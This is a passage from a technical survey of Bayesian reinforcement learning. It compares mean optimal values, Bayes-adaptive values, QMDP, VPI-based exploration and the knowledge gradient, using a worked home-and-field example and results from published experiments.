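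The mean optimal action value comes from planning first. Each possible MDP M has its own table of optimal action values, Q*(s, a; M), and the agent averages these tables over the posterior:

Q(s, a) = E[ Q*(s, a; M) ]

In practice, it draws many MDPs from the posterior, solves each one and averages the answers.

For the Bayes-adaptive value, the agent averages and plans in alternation, updating the belief b at every step:

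Q(s, b, a) = E[ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, b′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, written for actions, and outside very small problems the agent can only approximate its solution.

### Why the values come in a fixed order

A fixed policy here means one that depends only on the physical state, not on what the agent has learned. Write V^π(s; M) for what policy π earns in M, V*(s; M) for the most that any policy can earn there, and V(s, b) for the Bayes-adaptive value. Then

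max over π of E[ V^π(s; M) ] ≤ V(s, b) ≤ max over a of E[ Q*(s, a; M) ] ≤ E[ V*(s; M) ]

The first inequality holds because a Bayes-adaptive agent can ignore what it learns, so every fixed policy is one of its possible plans. Its best plan therefore earns at least as much reward as any fixed policy.

An action's mean optimal value under the posterior is never below its Bayes-adaptive value. Suppose an agent takes any action a in state s and then follows the best Bayes-adaptive plan. In any particular MDP M, it earns at most Q*(s, a; M) on average, because even an agent that knew M could earn no more after starting with a. This bound holds for every M, so it also holds for the average over the posterior.

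The last inequality holds because an agent that can choose the best action for each possible MDP does at least as well as one that must choose a single action for all of them.

*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves a similar chain of inequalities by swapping the order of "max" and "sum" in the Bellman equation. Moving the maximum inside the sum lets the agent choose after it has learned more, which cannot lower the value.

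### Where the mean-model value fits

If only the rewards are unknown, the highest mean-model value in a state equals the expected value of the best fixed policy. A fixed policy visits each state and action a known discounted number of times, d(s, a), and its value is the sum of d(s, a) × R(s, a). This sum is linear in the rewards, so every fixed policy's average value over the posterior equals its value at the average rewards. This holds even if beliefs about different rewards are correlated.

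When transitions are uncertain and the process can return to the same state, the expected value under the posterior can differ from the value in the mean model. For example, suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 at each step and then either keeps running or breaks down for good. Its chance of breaking down at each step is either 0 or 0.1, and the agent considers both equally likely. At a discount factor of 0.99, the machine is worth 100 if it never breaks down and about 9.2 if the chance is 0.1, so its expected value is about 54.6. The mean model uses the average chance, 0.05, and gives a value of only about 16.8.

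The mean model treats outcomes at different steps as independent. A machine that cannot break today cannot break tomorrow either, but the mean model draws the outcome afresh each time. If the process never repeats a state-action pair, and beliefs about different transitions are independent, each unknown probability is used at most once and the equality holds.

The mean model can also overestimate value. Suppose the agent waits at a door whose probability of opening at each step is either 0 or 0.1, again equally likely, and collects 100 when it opens. Waiting is worth about 45.9 on average, but the mean model puts it at 84.0 because in that model the door always opens eventually. With only one action, all the values in the chain above equal 45.9, so the mean-model value exceeds them all. When transitions are uncertain, the mean-model value is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on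 what a learning agent can earn.

### The home-and-field values

In the home-and-field process only a reward is unknown, so the mean-model value is also the best fixed policy's expected value. Staying home forever is worth 100. With Work at its mean of 0.8, an agent in the field does best to return home at once, which is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99. Going from home to the field is therefore worth 0.99 × 99 = 98.01.

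For the mean optimal values, let μ be the true mean of Work. An agent at home who knew μ would either stay forever or walk to the field and work forever, so V*(home; μ) is the larger of 100 and 99μ. In the field the choice is between 100μ and 99. Averaging these over the belief about μ, with the same normal formula as for VPI, gives about 111.07 at home and 110.87 in the field. The action values follow by adding one step in front:

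| State and action | Mean-model value | Mean optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| Home, Stay | 100 | 110.96 |
| Home, Go | 98.01 | 109.76 |
| Field, Work | 98.81 | 110.56 |
| Field, Return | 99 | 109.96 |

Both columns wrongly recommend Stay at home. Suppose the agent goes to the field, works ten times, and then commits to whichever of Work and Return looks better. The change in its estimate after ten payments has a standard deviation of about 0.42, and this plan is worth about 104.30 from home. The Bayes-adaptive value at home is therefore at least 104.30 and, by the chain of inequalities, at most 110.96. Go is better than Stay because staying for one step first only postpones a plan worth more than 100.

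The mean-model values miss this because the mean model contains nothing to learn. The mean optimal values fail because they are computed as if the agent would know μ after staying at home, when in fact it learns nothing about μ there. The figure for Stay is 1 + 0.99 × 111.07, where 111.07 is what the agent would earn if it knew μ from the next step on.

The value of Go assumes the same free knowledge, so the comparison between the two actions no longer depends on which one is informative. The values differ mostly because of what the agent loses by walking. An agent that follows the mean optimal values stays at home, recalculates 110.96 at the next step, and stays again. It earns 100 in total while always expecting nearly 111.

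### The same flaw in partially observed problems

Researchers already knew this flaw from work on partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent knows the rewards and transitions but must infer the current state from noisy observations. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced QMDP, an approximation that takes little compute. The agent solves the problem as if it could see the state, then averages the resulting action values over its belief about the current state.

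An unknown MDP is a special case of a partially observable MDP in which the hidden part of the state is the identity of the MDP, which never changes. QMDP then yields exactly the mean optimal action value. Fellows and colleagues draw this parallel and call the Bayesian version QBRL. In both settings, the agent calculates as if all its uncertainty will vanish after the next action.

*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives a small example of how the QMDP assumption can mislead an agent. The agent has to guess its hidden state with action x or y, and can first take a third action, w, which provides no information about the state. The best achievable value is 0.5. Under the QMDP assumption, w reveals the state and the agent then guesses correctly, so w appears to be worth γ, which is close to 1. The agent therefore takes w and puts off its guess.

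One refinement, the fast informed bound, assumes that the agent learns each state one step late. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proves that this bound is never looser than the QMDP bound. It helps when the hidden state keeps changing, but not for an unknown MDP with visible physical states. There, the identity of the MDP stays the same, so learning it one step late is as good as learning it now.

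An agent following QMDP can choose informative actions, but only by accident. Littman and colleagues had pointed out that such an agent sometimes never investigates, but *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* adds that this is not true in general. In the field example, the mean optimal value is 110.56 for Work and 109.96 for Return, so the agent works and learns about μ. Work has the higher value only because it gives an immediate reward of 0.8 and Return gives none, not because of the information it provides.

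This matters for a theorem by Fellows and colleagues, who prove that QBRL can miss every Bayes-optimal policy. They characterise QBRL's policies as posterior-weighted mixtures of policies that are each optimal in some single MDP. This describes an agent that draws one MDP from the posterior and acts on it, as in Thompson sampling, but not one that maximises the averaged values. Suppose one of two doors gives a reward of 10 and the other −100, the agent considers either door equally likely to be the good one, and listening gives −1. An agent that knew which door was which would never listen, so no such mixture includes listening. But opening a door gives −45 on average, so the averaged values favour listening. The theorem's conclusion still holds for averaged values, because the home-and-field agent that follows them never leaves home.

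Their experiment also provides evidence mainly about sampling. On a 7 × 7 search-and-rescue grid with eight hazards and four victims, an agent could listen for clues before moving. BootDQN+prior, which acts on sampled value functions, did not learn to listen, but a network trained towards the Bayes-adaptive value did.

Despite these faults, the mean optimal value is useful as an upper bound. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that the QMDP bound is at least as tight as the plain average of V*. At home, the QMDP bound is 110.96 and the plain average is 111.07. A planner can discard an action if its upper bound is below the value that another action is guaranteed to achieve.

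### A posterior directly over optimal action values

The mean optimal value of an action is the average of a distribution over its possible optimal values, and the spread of that distribution shows how much the agent could still learn. Methods usually obtain this distribution by keeping a posterior over rewards and transitions and solving MDPs sampled from it. Some methods instead keep a posterior directly over the action values, without a model.

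Most of these methods adapt Q-learning, an algorithm that moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the best estimated value in the next state. The Bayesian versions treat the target as a noisy measurement of Q(s, a). In *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, Guo, Ho and Singh (2025) object that the target contains an earlier estimate, which is uncertain and changes during learning. The likelihood therefore changes too, and it is unclear what the resulting posterior represents or whether it converges to the true values.

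Their alternative uses the Bellman equation directly. They study tasks that end in a goal state and have no discounting, and they rearrange the equation to put the reward on one side:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Each candidate table of action values now predicts a reward for every state-action pair. When the agent tries a pair and sees its reward, it can discard the tables that predict a different one. The posterior is the prior restricted to the tables that remain. The method needs the transition probabilities of the pairs tried, so Guo and colleagues assume that the agent already knows them or learns them when it tries the pair.

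If rewards are deterministic, almost no randomly drawn table satisfies the equations exactly. Guo and colleagues therefore treat each reward as if it had normal noise, and gradually reduce the noise's standard deviation, which they call the tolerance. A population of candidate tables tracks the narrowing posterior by sequential Monte Carlo. At each stage, the algorithm reweights the tables by how well they fit, replaces poorly fitting tables with copies of better ones, and moves each table randomly in a way that preserves the target distribution. If the moves stop spreading the tables out, the algorithm raises the tolerance again.

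Too large a noise variance can reverse a decision even after the agent has tried every action. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and another gives 0 and then 1.5. With independent normal priors of mean zero, the agent prefers the worse route with probability above one half whenever the noise variance is more than half the prior variance. The noise weakens the link between successive steps, so the later reward has less influence on the first choice.

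### What a partly explored process leaves open

Until the agent has tried every state-action pair, many different tables of action values fit the data perfectly. Guo and colleagues illustrate this lack of identifiability with a single state and two actions, each with a reward of −1. "Loop" leads back to the same state and has a true value of −2, while "leave" ends the task and has a true value of −1. If the agent has tried only "loop", its one equation requires the value of "leave" to be exactly 1 above that of "loop". Any two values with that difference fit equally well, so the agent knows that it should leave but not what either action is worth.

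The home-and-field process has the same gap. After any number of steps at home, the agent's only equation is Q(Stay) − 0.99 × max(Q(Stay), Q(Go)) = 1. In one family of solutions, Q(Stay) is 100 and Q(Go) is at most 100. In the other, Q(Go) exceeds 100 and Q(Stay) is 1 + 0.99 × Q(Go), so if Q(Go) is 120, Q(Stay) is 119.8. The value of staying therefore depends on the field, even though the agent knows the reward for staying exactly. Only the prior determines how much weight each solution gets.

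In undiscounted tasks, trying every state-action pair does not fully solve the problem if the agent can circle forever without reaching the goal. If a table gives "loop" a higher value than "leave", its two terms for "loop" cancel, so it predicts a reward of 0 whether the value of looping is 10 or 10,000. The observed reward is −1, so the misfit is the same in both cases. Guo and colleagues prove that such processes always contain directions along which the likelihood stays constant however far the values move. A small tolerance or plenty of data makes all these tables improbable, but at a large tolerance they pull the posterior away from the truth. A discount factor below 1 helps, though only weakly if it is close to 1. A prior that rules out endless loops would also help, but designing one in general is an open problem.

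### Results on Deep Sea

Guo and colleagues tested the method on Deep Sea, a standard exploration benchmark. A diver starts in the top left corner of a grid of depth d and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. A treasure in the bottom right corner gives a reward of 1. Each move to the right gives a reward of −1/(100d) and each move to the left gives +1/(100d), so the rewards before the treasure favor moving away from it. The diver reaches the treasure only by moving right at every step. On a 10 × 10 grid, a diver who moves at random succeeds in one episode out of 512.

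Before each episode, the agent drew one table from its posterior and followed that table's best actions throughout. The main comparison was with posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), which draws a complete MDP and solves it. Guo and colleagues measured learning time as the first episode by which the average loss per episode, relative to the best policy, had fallen to 0.5. Learning time grew with depth d roughly as d^3.4 for the new method (d^3.6 with part of the adaptation switched off on larger grids) and d^6.8 for PSRL. At these rates, doubling the depth multiplies learning time by about 11 for the new method and about 111 for PSRL.

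These growth rates come from five random seeds per grid size, and a separate comparison of losses on the 10 × 10 grid comes from three runs. The two methods also started with different knowledge, because the new method treats a transition as known once the agent has tried it, while PSRL has to infer from repeated observations that the moves are deterministic. Guo and colleagues compensated by counting each of PSRL's observations ten times, but this difference may still explain part of the gap. Without further approximations, the new method's total computation grows with the square of the running time, because each update reprocesses all the data.

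## Exploring by the value of perfect information about an action

Two actions can have similar mean optimal values even when the agent is much less certain about one of them. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) adds a bonus to each action's mean for the agent's expected gain from learning the action's exact value. This bonus is Howard's value of perfect information, applied to action values. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) keeps the rule but computes the beliefs about action values from a posterior over MDPs.

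### The gain from learning one action's value

Let a₁ and a₂ be the actions with the highest and second-highest mean values, m₁ and m₂, in the current state. Suppose the agent could learn the exact optimal value q of some action a. Learning q helps only if it changes the agent's choice, which can happen in two ways.

If a is not the current favourite, the agent was going to take a₁ and expected m₁. It switches to a if q turns out to be above m₁, and gains q − m₁. If a is the favourite, the agent drops it when q turns out to be below m₂, takes a₂ instead, and gains m₂ − q. So

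Gain(q) = q − m₁ if a ≠ a₁ and q > m₁

Gain(q) = m₂ − q if a = a₁ and q < m₂

Gain(q) = 0 otherwise

The agent does not know q in advance, so it averages the gain over its belief about q:

VPI(s, a) = E[ Gain(q) ]

Trying a instead of the favourite lowers the expected value by m₁ − m_a, where m_a is the mean value of a. The net benefit is therefore VPI(s, a) − (m₁ − m_a). Since m₁ is the same for every action, the agent can choose the action with the highest m_a + VPI(s, a).

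Suppose one route is worth exactly 10 and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. The second has a mean of 8 and a VPI of ½ × (16 − 10) = 3, so it scores 11 and the agent tries it. If its value were equally likely to be 4 or 12, the mean would still be 8, but the VPI would be only 1 and the agent would take the first route. When the agent is nearly certain of every value, the bonuses are close to zero and the rule becomes greedy.

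Dearden, Friedman and Russell compared the VPI rule with Q-value sampling, in which the agent draws one value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. If an action has a 40% chance of being best, Q-value sampling picks it 40% of the time, whether it might be better than the others by 1 or by 100. VPI takes the size of the possible improvement into account.

Both papers describe VPI as an upper bound on the myopic value of exploring an action, and Amin and colleagues repeat this. The two correlated jobs in the field showed that such a bound can fail when beliefs are dependent, and beliefs about action values in an MDP usually are dependent. Anyone implementing the rule should also check the formula's source, because the survey by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues compares q with m₂ instead of m₁ in the condition for a non-favourite action, which would allow negative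 gains.

### Beliefs about action values without a model

Bayesian Q-learning is model-free, so the agent never estimates transition probabilities. For each state and action, it keeps a belief about the total discounted reward it would receive by taking the action and then behaving optimally. Dearden, Friedman and Russell assume that this total is normally distributed with unknown mean and precision. The mean is the action value. They justify the normal distribution by the central limit theorem, since the total is a sum of many random rewards when the discount factor is close to 1.

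A normal-gamma distribution describes beliefs about such a pair of unknowns with four numbers. The estimated mean is m, λ acts as the number of observations behind it, and α and β describe the noise. If the agent could observe a complete total x, it would update them as follows:

λ′ = λ + 1

m′ = (λm + x)/(λ + 1)

α′ = α + ½

β′ = β + λ(x − m)²/(2(λ + 1))

The variance of the belief about the action value is β/(λ(α − 1)). With m = 10, λ = 4, α = 3 and β = 8, the variance is 1. Observing a total of 10 lowers it to 0.64, but observing a total of 15 raises it to 1.44, because the agent's estimate of the reward noise increases. This cannot happen with the belief about Work, because the noise level there is known and so every payment narrows the belief.

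The method also assumes that beliefs about different state-action pairs are independent. This is harmless in the prior, but the Bellman equation links the value of each action to the values in the next state, so observations create correlations. In a chapter also titled *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues say the method forces independence by breaking these correlations. As a result, when the agent discovers a reward at the end of a corridor, its beliefs about the entrance don't change until it walks the corridor again, possibly several times. Dearden, Friedman and Andre cite this slow spread of information as a reason to use a model.

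The agent also never observes a complete total when it updates. It sees one reward r and the next state, and must estimate the rest from its current beliefs about that state. Dearden, Friedman and Russell offer two ways to do this. In moment updating, the agent imagines many possible totals from the next state but gives them the combined weight of one observation. It updates the mean as if it had observed r plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Its uncertainty about the next state's value increases the estimated noise, but λ still rises by a full observation. The agent therefore becomes confident too quickly and may settle on a poor policy. Gradually reducing the weight of old observations helps, but is ad hoc.

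In mixture updating, the agent computes the posterior it would have after each possible total, weights each posterior by the probability of that total, and replaces the mixture with the closest normal-gamma distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The result is more cautious, but each update requires numerical integration.

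With moment updating, the estimated means converge to the true action values and the variances to zero, provided the agent tries every action infinitely often in every state. The VPI rule does not guarantee that the agent will keep trying every action, as Dearden, Friedman and Russell acknowledge. They suggest adding random choices to ensure that it does. They had no convergence proof for mixture updating.

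### A correction to the formula

With normal-gamma beliefs, VPI has a closed form, but the one in the 1998 paper is wrong. Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2012), in *Decentralized Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Online Agent Collaboration*, point out that adding the same constant to every action value should leave VPI unchanged, since only differences matter. In the published formula it does not, and a large enough constant makes VPI negative. The correct version is

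VPI = (m − m₁) · Pr(q > m₁) + B(m₁) if a ≠ a₁

VPI = (m₂ − m) · Pr(q < m₂) + B(m₂) if a = a₁

where m is the mean for the action in question and

B(x) = √(β/(2πλ)) · Γ(α − ½)/Γ(α) · (1 + λ(x − m)²/(2β))^(½ − α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In place of B(x), the faulty formula had a term that depended on m alone, not on the distance between m and the rival's mean. It is unclear whether the 1998 experiments used the faulty formula.

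### Three small tasks and a stronger baseline

Dearden, Friedman and Russell tested their agents on three tasks. In the chain task, one action moves the agent forward through five states and earns a reward of 10 each time it is performed in the last state, while the other returns the agent to the start for a reward of 2. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and performs the other action. The loop task has two five-step circuits from a shared start, with rewards of 1 and 2 per lap. In the maze task, which has 264 states, the agent should collect three flags before it reaches the goal.

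The table shows the average total reward in the first and second phases of learning. Each phase lasted 1,000 steps in the chain and loop and 20,000 in the maze. IEQL+ is an earlier method that adds an exploration bonus and passes it back from state to state. In *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, Strens (2000) ran ordinary Q-learning with occasional random actions on the same tasks. The second row and the best possible scores come from that paper. Strens averaged 256 runs in the chain and loop and 16 in the maze, while the 1998 results are averages over ten runs.

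| Method | Chain | Loop | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with random actions, 1998 | 1,519 / 1,611 | 186 / 198 | 105 / 161 |
| Q-learning with random actions, Strens | 1,594 / 1,597 | 337 / 392 | 655 / 1,135 |
| IEQL+ | 2,344 / 2,557 | 264 / 293 | 269 / 253 |
| VPI, moment updating | 1,875 / 2,234 | 317 / 340 | 403 / 660 |
| VPI, mixture updating | 1,697 / 2,417 | 326 / 340 | 818 / 1,100 |
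| Best possible per phase | 3,677 | 400 | about 1,860–1,900 |

In the 1998 comparison, VPI with mixture updating did best in the maze and the loop and came second to IEQL+ in the second phase of the chain. Strens's results suggest a much smaller advantage. In them, the same simple kind of exploration scored six times as much in the first phase of the maze as in 1998, although Dearden, Friedman and Russell reported tuning every method as well as they could. In the second phase, it outscored VPI slightly in the maze and clearly in the loop. VPI still led in the first phase of the maze, which is some evidence that it helps when the agent has few observations.

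The loop results also suggest that the VPI agent sometimes settled on the worse circuit. In the second phase, both versions averaged 340 with a standard deviation of 91.7. An agent earns 400 if it always takes the better circuit and 200 if it always takes the worse one. Seven runs at 400 and three at 200 would give that average and standard deviation, so three of the ten agents had probably settled on the worse circuit.

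Later comparisons added little evidence about VPI. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) reported scores of 965 in the maze and 388 in the loop for a tree search that approximates the Bayes-adaptive value, compared with 818 and 326 for VPI. It took the VPI scores from Strens, who had copied them from the 1998 paper, so all three comparisons use VPI scores from the same ten runs of the model-free method.

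### Computing the beliefs from sampled MDPs

With a posterior over MDPs, the agent can estimate action values without treating them as independent. Dearden, Friedman and Andre start with the most direct method, global sampling. The agent draws k MDPs from the posterior and solves each one, then averages the optimal values to estimate their means and the gains to estimate VPI. Each sampled table of values satisfies the Bellman equation for its own MDP, so the correlations between states are correct. With enough samples, the estimates are as accurate as the posterior allows, but the agent has to solve k MDPs before every action.

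The prior affects how useful the samples are. With 56 possible next states and a Dirichlet count of 1 for each, ten identical transitions in a row raise the predicted probability of that outcome to only 11/66, or 1/6. Most of the sampled MDPs would then give much of the probability to transitions that can't happen. Dearden, Friedman and Andre therefore also describe a sparse prior, under which only a few next states are likely to be possible. It gives most of the probability to outcomes the agent has already seen and leaves some for new ones.

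Importance sampling saves computation by reusing solved MDPs. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of every sampled MDP by the probability of the observed reward and transition under that MDP, divided by their probability under the whole posterior. In the example of the machine whose chance of breaking down at each step is either 0 or 0.1, suppose the agent has sampled one MDP of each type, each with a weight of 1. If the machine runs for one step, the weights become 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 and 0.9/0.95 ≈ 0.95. If it then breaks down, the weight of the MDP with no chance of a breakdown drops to zero.

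Reweighting requires no new planning, because the action values in each sampled MDP stay the same. The estimates converge to the correct values as the number of samples grows, but they become unreliable when most of the weight falls on a few MDPs. The agent also cannot give weight to an MDP it never drew. When the total weight falls below a threshold, the agent draws new MDPs from the current posterior and solves them.

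The agent can also repair its samples. If beliefs about different state-action pairs are independent, an observation changes the posterior only for the pair that produced it, so the agent redraws only that pair's reward and transition probabilities in each sampled MDP. The repaired MDPs are correct draws from the new posterior, but their action values are slightly out of date. The agent corrects these values by prioritized sweeping, which applies the Bellman equation first to the states whose values are likely to change most. Stopping the sweep early saves time but leaves some error in the values.

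Local sampling avoids complete MDPs. The agent stores a belief about each action value, as in Bayesian Q-learning, and updates it by drawing a reward, transition probabilities and next-state action values, then combining them in the Bellman equation. Repeating this k times gives k samples for one state-action pair. This saves computation, but it draws the next-state values independently, which brings back the false assumption of the 1998 method. Suppose two actions in the next state lead to the same place, so their values are always equal, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The better of the two is worth 10 on average, but the better of two independent normal draws averages 10.56. Dearden, Friedman and Andre hoped that discounting would weaken the effect of such dependencies, but they had not yet tested local sampling.

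Sampling MDPs is slow even on later hardware. In simulations by Teacy and colleagues of drones that jointly patrol a road, a VPI agent that sampled and solved MDPs took about 11 seconds per decision, while one that used model-free Bayesian Q-learning took 0.2 seconds. But the model-free agent needed more exploration, and its performance depended more on the choice of prior.

### Smoothing a small set of samples

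VPI depends on the cases in which an action turns out unexpectedly good or bad, and a small sample can miss them. If an action has a 5% chance of being better than the favourite, 20 independent samples will include no such case about 36% of the time. The estimated VPI is then zero, even though trying the action might be worthwhile.

Dearden, Friedman and Andre tried two ways of turning the samples into a continuous distribution. The first fits a single normal distribution to their mean and variance. This works badly early in learning, when the samples are widely scattered and skewed towards high values. They are skewed because the Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions, so one very good action in a sampled MDP can raise the values of many states. The second, kernel estimation, places a normal distribution around each sample and averages these distributions. This preserves the skew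 while giving some probability to values between and beyond the samples. The width of the distributions depends on the average squared distance between samples. If they are too narrow, the result has spikes at the samples, and if they are too wide, it is nearly flat.

### The trap and maze experiments

Dearden, Friedman and Andre tested the model-based agents on two mazes with 18 and 56 states. An agent earned 1 for each flag it brought to the goal and −10 for entering a trap, and each move had a 10% chance of going sideways. They compared these agents with one that used prioritized sweeping on a single estimated model, with its exploration parameter tuned separately for each maze. They scored each agent by its discounted future reward at each point during learning, averaged over ten runs. This score reflects the reward lost to continued exploration, which a test of the final policy would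 leave out.

In the 18-state trap maze, all the Bayesian agents except those with very few samples beat prioritized sweeping. They entered the trap a few times and then avoided it, although they were still unsure of its exact value. They did so because an agent can be quite uncertain about an action and still have almost nothing to gain from learning more. For example, if the belief is normal and the favourite's value is known, an action whose mean is three standard deviations below the favourite's has a VPI of only 0.0004 standard deviations.

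In the 56-state maze, the Bayesian agents initially explored more widely and performed better than prioritized sweeping. Global sampling performed best but needed about ten times as much computation as sampling with repair. Importance sampling took about half as long as global sampling, but it converged late and in some runs not at all. Sampling with repair therefore offered the best compromise between performance and computation.

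Dearden, Friedman and Andre reduced the number of sampled MDPs to 20 to make the effect of smoothing easier to see. Kernel estimation did very well. Without smoothing, the agent missed the best strategy, collecting two flags, in two of the ten runs. With a single normal distribution, the agent was still exploring after 1,500 steps, when agents using the other methods had settled.

Two failures in ten runs are weak evidence for a difference in reliability. If the kernel agent's true failure rate were also one in five, it would still have about an 11% chance of completing ten runs without a failure. The experiments show that the rule can find good strategies in mazes designed to mislead exploring agents, and the formula clearly explains the trap results. But the experiments can't show how often the rule gets stuck in general or how its performance changes in larger problems. Theory doesn't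 answer these questions either, since Ghavamzadeh and colleagues list the method's theoretical properties as unknown. They consider its myopic treatment of information its main limitation.

### Why the agent never leaves home

The home-and-field process shows a more basic weakness. An agent that knew μ, the mean reward of Work, would value Stay at 100 when μ is below about 1.01 and at 1 + 98.01μ otherwise. In the latter case, it would stay for one step and then go to work in the field for good. It would value Go at 98.01 when μ is below 0.99 and at 99μ otherwise. Averaging these values and the corresponding gains over the agent's belief gives the following scores.

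| Action at home | Mean optimal value | VPI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 110.96 | 6.81 | 117.77 |
| Go | 109.76 | 7.80 | 117.56 |

The agent stays, learns nothing, and computes the same scores at every later step. More computation would not help, because these scores are already the exact values that global sampling approaches as the number of samples grows.

Stay has a large VPI although its reward is known and staying reveals nothing. An agent that stays forever earns exactly 100. Stay's value is uncertain because mean optimal values are computed as if the agent knew μ without having to learn it, and the bonus rewards the agent for this uncertainty.

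The gain function adds a second error by changing one action value while holding the other at its mean. About 95% of Stay's VPI comes from cases where μ is below 1.01. Stay is then worth 100, and the gain function uses Go's mean of 109.76 as the value of switching. But Go is worth at most 100 in those cases, so switching gains nothing. Learning both action values before choosing would raise the agent's expected value only from 110.96 to 111.07.

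The two inflated scores are so close that small changes can reverse the decision. If the standard deviation of the belief about Work were 1 instead of 0.5, Go would score higher by about 0.02. If the agent could choose Work directly, without walking first, Work would score higher by about 0.06. Dearden, Friedman and Russell likewise found that priors with larger variances usually gave better results, though their agent did not have a model.

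If Stay lost its bonus, it would score 110.96 and the agent would go to the field, since Go scores 117.56. But walking to the field does not reveal a payment either, so a rule that gave bonuses only to actions that immediately produce useful observations would also remove Go's bonus. Go would then score 109.76, and the agent would stay home. An agent that started in the field would work, because Work scores about 118.4 there and Return about 117.5. From home, the agent never reaches that choice, so it earns 100 instead of the 104.30 it could expect from a trial of ten payments.

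## Looking one observation ahead and solving the process again

The VPI rule gives Stay a bonus of 6.81 even though staying at home reveals nothing. The knowledge gradient avoids this error because it counts only what the agent would learn from the next reward and next state. For each possible outcome of an action, the agent solves the process again under the belief it would then hold and calculates how much more it would expect to earn.

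### The score of an action

Write V(s; b) for the value of state s in the mean model under belief b. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and moves to s′, its belief changes from b to b′. The knowledge gradient is the average rise in the value of the next state:

KG(s, a) = E[ V(s′; b′) − V(s′; b) ]

The agent discounts this rise by one step and adds it to the mean-model action value:

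score(s, a) = Q(s, a; b) + γ · KG(s, a)

The average is over the posterior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each observation given the agent's uncertainty about the MDP. For a normal reward, this distribution has mean m and variance σ² + τ², so the first payment from Work has a predicted mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.12.

With a single state, the score gives the same choices as the online KG rule for bandits. Raising the best mean reward by one unit raises the value of that state by 1/(1 − γ), so the score weights the increase in mean reward by γ/(1 − γ), which equals H for endless play.

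Now suppose an agent is already in the field. Under its current belief, its best plan is to return home, so its position is worth 99 under the mean model. After one payment, its estimate for Work moves to m′, and the field is worth the larger of 100m′ and 99. The plan changes only if the payment is above 1.75, which would lift m′ above 0.99. The probability of this is about 0.20. By the normal formula, with a gap of 0.19 and s = 0.224, the field's value rises by 100 × 0.0246 = 2.46 on average.

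| Action in the field | Mean-model value | γ × KG | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 98.81 | 2.44 | 101.25 |
| Return | 99 | 0 | 99 |

The agent therefore works, whereas under certainty equivalence it would have gone home. It then repeats the calculation with its new belief. It works a second time if its estimate is still above about 0.68. This requires a first payment above about 0.18, which has probability 0.71. If the agent starts at home, neither Stay nor Go produces an observation, so both have a KG of zero and the agent stays there.

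### One step of the Bayes-adaptive plan

The two terms that contain V(s′; b) cancel when the score is written out in full, which leaves

score(s, a) = E[ r + γ V(s′; b′) ]

This is the right-hand side of the Bayes-adaptive Bellman equation with one substitution. The KG agent updates the belief once and then uses the value of a mean model with that belief held fixed, whereas the full equation updates the belief at every step of the plan.

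*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) describes solving the full equation as backward induction over pairs of states and beliefs. KG performs a single stage of that induction. The tree search of Guez and colleagues looks further ahead, but it branches at every step.

If only the rewards are unknown, the KG score is the expected reward from taking the action, observing the result, and then committing to the best fixed policy. The agent could follow this plan, so the score cannot exceed the Bayes-adaptive action value. By the policy-improvement argument that Edwards and colleagues give for bandits, the KG agent's expected reward is at least as high as its highest KG score.

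The agent can therefore expect at least 101.25 in the field. Ten payments followed by a commitment would be worth about 105.35 from there, so the score includes only about a third of that plan's advantage over going home. The rest comes from combinations of payments that KG doesn't evaluate.

When transitions are uncertain, KG can be nonzero even if information cannot improve any decision. The machine that may break down has only one action, so its KG should be zero. A running machine is worth 16.8 in the mean model. If it runs for another step, its average chance of breaking down falls from 0.05 to about 0.047, and its value in the new mean model rises to 17.6. The machine survives that step with probability 0.95, so its KG is about 0.73. For the door that may never open, the same calculation gives about −0.74.

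These amounts partly correct the mean model's errors and don't come from better decisions. The agent can remove them by comparing, in the same updated model, the new best policy with the one it would have followed without the observation. The difference is never negative, and it is zero for both the machine and the door. If only rewards are unknown, its average equals that of KG.

*Optimal learning of transition probabilities in the two-agent newsvendor problem* (Ryzhov, Valdez-Vivas and Powell, 2010) considers a manager who divides resources among requests without seeing the true demand. The requesting party tends to ask for more than it needs, so the manager has to learn how much to discount each bid while every bad allocation costs money.

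### The algorithm and its cost

A direct implementation takes five steps at each decision.

1. Solve the mean model under the current belief and store its state values and action values.
2. For each available action, draw K possible outcomes from the predictive distribution, each consisting of a reward and a next state.
3. For each outcome, update a copy of the belief, solve the new mean model, and record how much the value of the next state has risen.
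4. Average the K rises for each action, multiply by γ, and add the result to the stored action value.
5. Take the action with the highest score, observe the real outcome, and update the real belief.

With A actions and K possible outcomes per action, the agent solves up to AK + 1 processes for one decision, which is 121 for four actions and 30 outcomes. In a process with 100 states, one pass of value iteration takes 40,000 multiplications if every state can follow every other. At a discount factor of 0.99, shrinking the error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 690 passes, so the total is more than three billion multiplications per decision.

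An action with a known reward and known transitions has a KG of zero, so the agent doesn't need to calculate it. If an action has a known reward and three possible next states, there are only three updated beliefs, and the agent can weight each by its probability instead of sampling. When the only unknown is one normally distributed reward, the value of every fixed policy is a straight line as a function of that reward's new estimate. The agent can then use the method for correlated beliefs to compute the expected value of the highest line exactly. In the field example, there are two lines, 100m′ and 99.

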